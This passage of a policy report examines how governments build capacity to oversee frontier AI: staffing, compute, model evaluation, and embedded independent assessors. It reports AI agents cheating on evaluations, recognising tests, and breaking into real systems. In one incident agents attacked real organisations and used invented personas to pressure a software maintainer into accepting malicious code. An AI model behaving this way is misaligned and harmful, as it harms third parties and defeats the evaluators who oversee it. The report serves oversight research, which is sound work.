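Meanwhile, more than 300,000 employees left the federal government in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the administration pushed out almost 20,000 technology staff. The Department of Homeland Security had recruited roughly 50 people to an AI Corps in 2024, and several of them resigned or accepted the administration's deferred resignation offer. Figures for NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, are harder to find. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* gives 73 layoffs, but this is weak evidence for the exact number because the summary is machine-written.

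Nobody seems to know how many of those who left understood frontier AI. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, had no data on recent AI hires but doubted that agencies would have let people with such scarce skills go, according to The Jackpot's *Trump’s Tech Force Treads Familiar Ground for Former Government Tech Leaders*.

In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, a fellowship that places early-career technologists in agencies for two years, mostly on salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. It aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026. Federal News Network (2026) reported that about 35,000 people expressed interest and just under 10,000 had applied by March. But in May only 10 of the programme's roughly 200 hires had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

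Some of the delay came from ordinary federal employment rules and procedures. The Energy Department's chief information officer pointed to the length of onboarding. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal cloud-security programme, blamed the hiring preference for veterans in a LinkedIn post, and was put on administrative leave for a time as a result.

Five hundred recruits are about one for every forty technology workers who left. Most of the recruits probably can't judge a frontier lab's claims, because the programme was designed to modernise government systems and recruits mainly young software and data engineers. The Pentagon's version comes somewhat closer to finding people who can, since it seeks hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning and data systems (Jamison 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). The government will also have to retain its recruits,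 because a two-year fellow may leave soon after becoming useful. A House bill would give fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

### CAISI's missing director

CAISI needs far fewer people than the Tech Force, but it has struggled to keep even a director. Elizabeth Kelly, who led it under its earlier name, stepped down shortly after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it.

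Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced Burns out that Thursday. Officials were worried about the new director's past at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. Goldman adds that unnamed officials said nobody had told them of the appointment. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports instead that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. In every version, the government selected someone with first-hand experience of frontier research and then changed its mind, which higher pay or faster hiring would not have prevented.

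The replacement, Chris Fall, was a former Energy Department official who had spent nearly four years at the research non-profit MITRE. He resigned in July after about three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

By the autumn CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials closer to the president's advisers. The move might give them more influence over decisions, but it could also leave a small organisation short of people, since CAISI had slightly over 20 staff when the surge study was written. CAISI may not have been about to replace them, as a NIST careers page (2026) listed no openings on its frontier assessment or partnerships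 teams at the end of September.

### Britain's larger institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about 200 people, according to a 2026 job advertisement for a director. That is roughly ten times as many as CAISI had in 2025. More than 100 are technical staff, and its leaders include people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IFP's proposed staff of 184 would bring CAISI close to UK AISI's size.

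UK AISI adds a special allowance to salaries so that it can pay more than civil service scales allow. One job advertisement, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offers £125,000 to £145,000, of which £68,770 is base salary. At the top rate, the allowance is more than half the total. At recent exchange rates, the pay on offer is near the top of the Tech Force scale but still far below what leading researchers earn at the labs, so higher pay probably doesn't explain most of Britain's lead over CAISI.

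Nationality rules may explain some of it. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Not every role needs vetting. Security Clearance, the usual level, generally requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten, so the most secret work is still closed to many foreign researchers.

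These figures cover recruitment, not how long people stay, and the British institute has also had an interim director. The European Union's AI Office has had more obvious difficulty hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 and that its safety unit had no head. One of the researchers it hired came from UK AISI, so governments are also competing with each other for staff.

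### Where hiring experts could fail

The cost of bringing frontier expertise into CAISI looks small: the Institute for Progress puts it at $3.5 million, about 4% of the budget it proposes for the centre. The larger risk is that the government pays to recruit and train people who then leave for the labs. The government would still benefit from their work before they left, but officials who hope for a job at a lab may be reluctant to offend it.

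People who come from companies bring conflicts of interest. Many hold shares or options whose value could depend on what the government decides. Selling them for a few weeks' service is unattractive, and restrictions on later work can last much longer than the appointment. The Tech Force planned to borrow managers from about 30 partner companies, and Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) noted that the Tech Force had not settled how they would avoid such conflicts. The government could loosen the rules by designating people as "special government employees", a status for those who serve only part of the year, or by using contractors. Either would speed up hiring but weaken a safeguard that matters most when officials are judging the expert's own employer. Non-profit staff avoid some of these problems, but a foundation may be paying their salaries,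 which raises a separate question about influence.

A reserve could also fail when the government needed it most. In a serious AI crisis, companies would want to keep their best security people, and several agencies might call the same few experts. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges both problems. Contracts signed in advance would help, but a government that relied on them should probably run practice call-ups to check how many people report.

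AI skills also go out of date quickly. The institute expects the distribution of AI talent to shift from quarter to quarter, which favours short appointments and regular exchanges with the labs. But officials also need time to learn how government works and to develop judgement about particular companies. An agency needs some turnover to stay current, but too much leaves it with nobody who remembers what a company has promised in the past.

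AI may take over part of the experts' work. The General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency already want AI tools to make their remaining staff more productive while they limit hiring, according to Federal News Network. If AI could also test frontier models and investigate their failures, a government might need far fewer specialists than the reports suggest. But if it used a lab's own model to check that lab's claims, it would still be relying on the lab. The government would still need some people who could check the AI's work, and computers to run tools that the lab did not control.

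## What would government-controlled compute be for?

Government experts need some computers that the labs do not control, but how many depends on what they are used for. Proposals for government compute combine four purposes: testing models, running them on classified networks, supporting academic and safety research, and training models for the state. Testing might take a few hundred AI chips, while training a frontier model could take 100,000 or more. The estimates below use round-number assumptions and could easily be several times too high or too low.

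### Testing models

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one modern eight-chip server. Testing needs more hardware because evaluators run the model many times. If they set it 1,000 tasks, with 100 attempts at each task and a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, the model would produce 100 billion tokens. If a rack of 72 chips produces 100,000 tokens a second, it would need about 12 days. Ten racks would finish in little more than a day, leaving capacity for other experiments, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards.

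Demand for computing to run tests will probably grow. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the IFP report, cites data suggesting that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months. If the number of tokens needed grows at the same rate, the same set of tests would take about eleven times as much computing after two years.

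A government could rent compute for most of this testing. The work comes in bursts, so if it bought enough chips for the busiest week, many would sit idle in other weeks. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented servers. A closed model usually stays on its developer's servers and evaluators access it remotely, so a government cluster doesn't help unless the developer hands over the weights.

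The main objection to renting compute is that the cloud provider may have a stake in the test results. Google develops frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Tests that use classified information about weapons also need machines cleared to handle it.

### Running models on classified networks

If 100,000 officials each used a million tokens a day, 12 racks would cover the average load at the same assumed speed. Allowing four times that capacity for busy hours brings the total to roughly 3,500 chips. If officials start running AI agents that work all day, they could need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

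The Energy Department already has a machine of about the smaller size, the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has 2,560 Nvidia processors that each combine a GPU and a CPU. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, has since announced two more machines for Los Alamos, including Mission, which is meant for classified work. The size of the intelligence agencies' clusters is harder to estimate because most details are secret.

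Cloud companies also rent out computing on secret and top-secret networks. In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion to add about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for US government customers, including on those networks. The plan is much larger than anything at Los Alamos, so the government apparently expects to rent most of its computing for classified AI.

Renting chips leaves the government dependent on a supplier, but owning them would only partly fix that. If the government got into a dispute with the company that made the model, it could still lose the right to use the model or stop getting new versions.

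Government ownership makes the most sense for the most sensitive uses. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that divides the system into sealed parts and uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks it could be built now with proven technology. But the design requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

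### Academic and safety research

University researchers often cannot afford to run large models, let alone examine how they work inside. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) aims to help by providing computing, data and models. Its pilot began in January 2024 as a partnership between the National Science Foundation, 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent.

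The NAIRR pilot is small for a national programme. It served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF is paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run the pilot's successor, but the money covers coordination, a portal and user support, not a large machine. NSF also has about $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, at $4–12 million each over five years. Fist and colleagues estimate that a rack-scale system costs over $3 million, so a hub that spent its whole budget on hardware could buy between one and four.

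The foundation's Horizon, in Texas, is the most powerful academic supercomputer in the United States. It opened to early users in November 2026. Yarbrough (2026) reports in *Horizon Opens to Early Users* that it has 4,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and a new 20-megawatt data centre. If the GPUs were divided equally among the teams and educators in the NAIRR pilot, each would get about four and would have to share them with researchers studying earthquakes and storms.

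Britain's AI Research Resource is similar in size. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and has been fully operational since July 2025. That month, the government promised to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. UK AISI has priority access, so one public machine serves both university research and government testing. Sharing it seems a sensible way to keep expensive chips in use, at least for unclassified work.

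Researchers can do much of their work on rented chips, and companies already donate cloud credits to the NAIRR pilot. Whether renting is cheaper than owning depends mostly on how steadily researchers use the chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, renting a GPU day and night costs about $26,000 a year. If building a large facility costs $60,000 per GPU, owning becomes cheaper after a little over two years of constant use, excluding electricity and staff. A national programme with a queue of users could keep its GPUs that busy, but a single laboratory often could not.

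Donated compute credits are a poor basis for safety research that might embarrass the donor, because the donor can decline to renew them. Chips alone are not enough for this research, since a team studying a closed frontier model also needs access to its weights.

### Training government models

The Energy Department has the largest plans. It leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand it (Burt, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October the mission was supporting 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

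Genesis is mainly a science programme, so it is not evidence that Washington has adopted the security reports' plans to build AGI. But its machines could train models. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that the first machine, Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is now running. Lux ranked 14th on the November list of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, it is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chip company AMD.

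The two larger machines, Equinox and Solstice, are for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* gives their planned sizes as 10,000 GPUs for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice. Both were still being planned in mid-2026, according to Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems*.

| Facility | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
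| Horizon, Texas | 4,000 GPUs, 20-megawatt data centre | early users, November 2026 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GPUs | running |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 GPUs | planned, mid-2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 GPUs | planned, mid-2026 |
| Amazon's cluster for Anthropic | nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own, less powerful chips | running, October 2025 |
| OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas | designed for 1.2 gigawatts | partly running, late 2025 |

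The Abilene site was designed for sixty times the power of Horizon's data centre. The company figures are about a year old, so the gap has probably widened. Solstice would have been a large cluster by 2025 standards, but companies will have kept building by the time it opens.

The existing academic machines can train small or specialised models and adapt existing ones, but they can't train models that compete with the most advanced ones. A training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would be a little above public estimates for the largest models of 2025. Horizon's advertised top speed for the number format commonly used in training is 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. By a rough calculation, the run would take more than five years at 30% of that speed, while a cluster of 100,000 similar chips would need about eleven weeks.

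A government would probably have to commission a new site for a frontier training run, although it could in principle rent a cluster. Few companies have a large enough cluster, and those that do need it for their own models or their biggest customers. A secret national project would also need unusual security.

Argonne's latest plan combines owning and renting. In July 2026 the laboratory asked industry how to build, run and pay for a centre with computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia will be an anchor partner. The first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money in 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), and Argonne wants largely to avoid using taxpayers' money. The $60,000 per GPU used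 above is this $6 billion divided by 100,000 GPUs, and the true figure would be higher if the first phase doesn't cover all of them.

Private finance makes it less clear who would control the centre. Argonne is looking for partners that might reserve some of its capacity, and they would presumably expect to keep it in a crisis unless their contracts said otherwise. The wider Genesis programme also relies on suppliers. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, $1.5 billion of it from Nvidia and AMD. These contributions may help science, but they don't give the government an independent supply of computing.

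### IFP's hardware testbeds

IFP proposes a much smaller and more specific use, which is developing ways to check how others use their AI chips without seeing their secrets. One idea is to measure a data centre's power use to tell whether it is training a model or only running one.

Fist and colleagues say a shortage of advanced hardware slows this work down. A single top-end AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. At $3 million a rack, $30 million would buy about ten racks, or 720 chips. Fist and colleagues want a consortium co-led by CAISI and industry to set up shared testbeds, partly with equipment donated by AI and cloud companies, and open them to government, industry and non-profits.

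Rented compute wouldn't be suitable here, because researchers would need to tamper with the equipment and sometimes break it. Cloud companies are unlikely to let customers open their servers and attach new devices to them.

The testbeds could later host a contest. Each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt and make mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run models but not train them. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught or proved that another team had cheated. The consortium would also coordinate a pilot data centre with built-in verification, and intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the verification.

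The plan's reliance on donations is a weakness, since the donors would include companies whose conduct might one day be checked using the technology. They could withhold their newest chips, and a method that works on old chips may fail on newer ones. Also, if China refused an agreement and AI companies did not want agreements among themselves, few people would use what was learned from the testbeds, though the loss would be only tens of millions of dollars.

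### Does compute pass the low-regret test?

The recommendation to build a testing cluster is probably robust. The cluster would cost $30 million, about a third of the annual budget that IFP wants for CAISI. Both the cluster and the experts who would use it would be useful in very different futures, for example to check AI products that the government buys or to examine a rival's open-weight model.

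Providing compute for researchers and classified networks can also be a robust recommendation if governments match it to demand. They can add racks as the number of users grows, and much of the work done on them would be useful even without AGI. Buying far ahead of demand is risky because chips become outdated quickly. Horizon uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but before it opened, NNSA had chosen the next generation, Vera Rubin, for its Los Alamos machines.

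Ageing chips are a bigger problem for frontier training than for the other purposes. A three-year-old cluster can still test a model, though perhaps more slowly, but a government using it to compete with companies would fall behind. If $6 billion of equipment lasted five years, it would lose an average of $1.2 billion in value each year, about 14 times CAISI's proposed budget. Private investors might cover the initial cost, but they would want a return.

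The value of a government frontier model also depends heavily on the scenario. It could be very valuable if a rival were racing ahead and American companies could not or would not help. But companies already have more chips and more experienced staff, so even then the government might do better to contract with them. If AI went rogue or progress was slow, a government model would have the same drawbacks as the crash programme in the invented example.

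Supporters of a large cluster can fairly reply that scientists would use it even if AGI never comes, and that may make Solstice a reasonable investment. But it also means that Solstice has to compete with other ways of funding science. The Energy Department has already faced reports that it is diverting research money to Genesis, though Darío Gil, the official in charge of Genesis, disputes them (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

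A government unsure whether to train models could pay cloud companies for the right to take over a set amount of capacity in an emergency, and practise moving its work onto their machines. These contracts would cost less than a new site, and the companies would keep replacing the chips. But the contracts might fail if every customer wanted the same capacity at once, or if the emergency involved the cloud company itself.

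For testing, the main obstacle is probably access to models rather than cost. A government can buy ten racks quite easily, but if companies keep their weights on their own servers, its evaluators will learn only as much about the leading closed models as the companies' terms of access allow.

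## What can government evaluators learn about a frontier model?

Evaluators first have to get access to a model. Even with the weights on their own machines, they would find it much easier to show that the model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't.

### From a threat to a result

Evaluators start by choosing a threat, because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything. Government bodies have mostly chosen cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, more recently, models that evade their developers' control. If the threat is a criminal group that uses AI to break into a company, evaluators list the steps the group would have to take, such as finding a way in, stealing passwords and moving between machines. They then ask which steps a model could make easier.

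They then build tasks that stand in for those steps. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On a cyber range (a simulated network), it must carry out a multi-step attack. The evaluators need to keep the solutions off the internet, or the next model may reproduce them from its training data.

Next, evaluators try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still have the skill to do so, so developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards. Evaluators also give the model software tools and let it work for longer. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. The institute has since shown that raising the limit on computing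 changes a model's score and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

Test results also depend on how many times the model attempts a task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will probably fail a single test, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If a model fails all 100 attempts, evaluators can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 3%, but an attacker who can run it thousands of times may still succeed at a rate that low.

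A score also means little without a human comparison. Evaluators can time specialists on the same tasks, or run a trial in which some novices work with the model and others with only a search engine. Task length usually means the time a skilled person needs. The AI Security Institute reports that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has quickened.

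Finally, the evaluators report to the developer, other officials and sometimes the public. A detailed account of how a model carried out an attack helps the developer fix the model but would also help attackers, so the public version usually contains less detail.

### What a government can add

Companies know far more than any government about how they trained a model and how people use it, but governments know more about some of the threats. Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work requires knowing how to build one, and much of that knowledge is secret. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hackers that they can't share widely. A company would struggle to write an accurate test on these subjects, or to mark the answers, without government help.

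NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from May 2026, describes new US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. A taskforce called TRAINS brings in specialists from other agencies. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

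Secrecy makes the results harder to trust, because outsiders can't check a classified test. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for advanced cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check this work. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. This looks like a cheap improvement, although it would take extra time.

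A government can also test open-weight models without their developers' permission. CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. UK AISI estimated that recent open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing open-weight models may be the most robust part of evaluation, since the results matter both to officials who fear losing a race and to those who fear misuse of a model that nobody can recall.

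### CAISI and UK AISI

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The announcement doesn't name those models or mention any result that changed a release, so the total is evidence of CAISI's activity but not of its influence. Only some of this work is public. Three published assessments were joint projects with the British institute: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, OpenAI's o1 a month later, and Kimi K3.

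CAISI, the American evaluator, has a small budget. Goldman reports that Congress approved up to $10 million for it in January 2026, the same ceiling an appropriations bill set for its predecessor in 2024. Congress also approved $55 million for NIST's wider AI research and measurement, some of which may support CAISI's work. IFP proposes $84 million for 184 staff. At that cost per person, $10 million would pay for about 22 people, roughly as many as CAISI had in 2025.

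UK AISI is much larger and publishes far more. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. It also tested the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally, and whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) sets out the institute's method for testing whether a model would sabotage safety research, and applies it to four models. In September the institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

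This range suggests that evaluators with more money and staff learn more. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, though, because it could have learned as much and shared its findings only with other officials.

### Why a test result can mislead

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. The cyber ranges that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to test Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there did not prove that the model could attack a well-defended network. Models also cheat, for instance by finding the answer without doing the task. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is one reason evaluators read transcripts as well as scores.

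Other errors make a model look safer than it is. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a computing environment sealed off from other systems). Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

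Models can also believe, or at least claim, that a real situation is a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. In a simulated replay of one scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real situations.

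Evidence often arrives too late as well. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their agents, ran a quick test of Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. In its June summary, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities. To be more confident, METR would have needed more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Seven weeks later, UK AISI found the model behaving in ways that AISI's evaluators had not anticipated.

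For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from these models had been low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

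Even a developer with all the data can still take months to find an incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed it.

The developer of a closed model also largely decides which version evaluators see, for how long, and with how much background information. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use models internally long before releasing them. It argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

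More money would help with some of these problems, but not with the lack of an agreed way to measure the risk of losing control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Officials who ask whether a model is "safe" may therefore learn only how well it does on those tests.

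### The test that reached real people

UK AISI's own testing went wrong in July 2026. The *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, AI agents acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The investigation found no resulting harm, but UK AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

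The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both steps are common practice, and the institute took them to measure the agents' full ability. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside the permitted scope, but other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. The security team shut everything down within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the activity had begun three days earlier and nobody had been watching the runs live.

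UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. These changes seem right, but if evaluators cut a model off from the real world entirely, they learn less about how it would behave there and make the test easier for the model to recognise.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A government cluster holding a company's model weights would be a far more attractive target.

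The incident slightly weakens the low-regret case for evaluation, because a careless test of a capable model could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Supporters of evaluation usually consider only the financial cost and leave out this risk. Better containment should keep the risk small, so a government that wants to test frontier models has to pay for security staff as well as evaluators.

### Private assessors inside the companies

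In autumn 2026 the companies began to offer another way to learn about their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting "employee-like" access. Six of them received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The stated reason was that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

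The terms were better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

The first large result of the new access came on 5 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as showing that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

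The access still revealed something the public could not have known. Anthropic's public report in August had said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it made the company sound further from the threshold than its staff believed it was.

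OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of the other two projects.

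| Assessor | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact any non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so and whether the findings depend on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; statements by employees need its formal confirmation or independent proof |
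| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce supports this point, saying that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because outsiders may know least about those models.

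Private assessors can probably start work sooner than a government can hire staff, and they now see more of some companies' work than an agency would from testing a finished model. But they lack classified knowledge, and they keep their access only as long as the company agrees. They also don't automatically share their findings with the government. Transluce's unredacted report, for example, will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

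### Does knowledge without authority change anything?

Evidence of dangerous behaviour sometimes leads developers to change their practices without a regulator's order. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed and set conditions for outside partners who run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. However, the models had already acted against real systems, which is much harder to ignore than a worrying test score.

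Disagreements over judgement have had less visible effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too crude to show much about the level of risk. In November METR and Anthropic disagreed again, about whether the July models had crossed the warning threshold. The answer may have mattered little, since both thought the danger was low. But a warning threshold is useful only if somebody acts on it early, and an evaluator without authority cannot overrule the company when they disagree.

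Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

Evaluators may most need a fairly modest power, which is to require companies to give them time and information. METR asked for both in its June summary, though the power to block releases attracts the most attention. Such a requirement could backfire, because companies that now lend CAISI models with the safeguards removed might offer only the legal minimum if they expected the results to count against them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, also objected in Goldman's article that evaluations could become a political tool for the administration. And on $10 million a year, CAISI would struggle to use such a power well, because a company could send it more documents than its staff had time to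 read.

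## How does early government access to frontier models work?

CAISI tests closed models only on terms that their developers accept. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a wider scheme for early access, which is also voluntary. Ten days later it used a different power to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Critics now doubt that any company can safely refuse a government request, while supporters see the scheme as a modest way to prepare for AI-assisted hacking.

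### Three kinds of access

"Early access" can mean three different arrangements.

| Kind of access | What the government does | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | CAISI's agreements with companies |
| Operational use | Puts a model to work in defence, intelligence or security before the public has it | Federal agencies' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
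| Sight of internal models | Learns about models that a company's staff use but may never release | No public federal scheme; private assessors such as METR do some of this |

In the sample of ten reports, early access for testing has the broadest support, including from Zelikow and colleagues and Egan and colleagues. Rosen and Covino argue most clearly for access to internal models. The reports hardly discuss early access for operational use. The Special Competitive Studies Project comes closest to proposing it, because it wants the state to have its own AGI.

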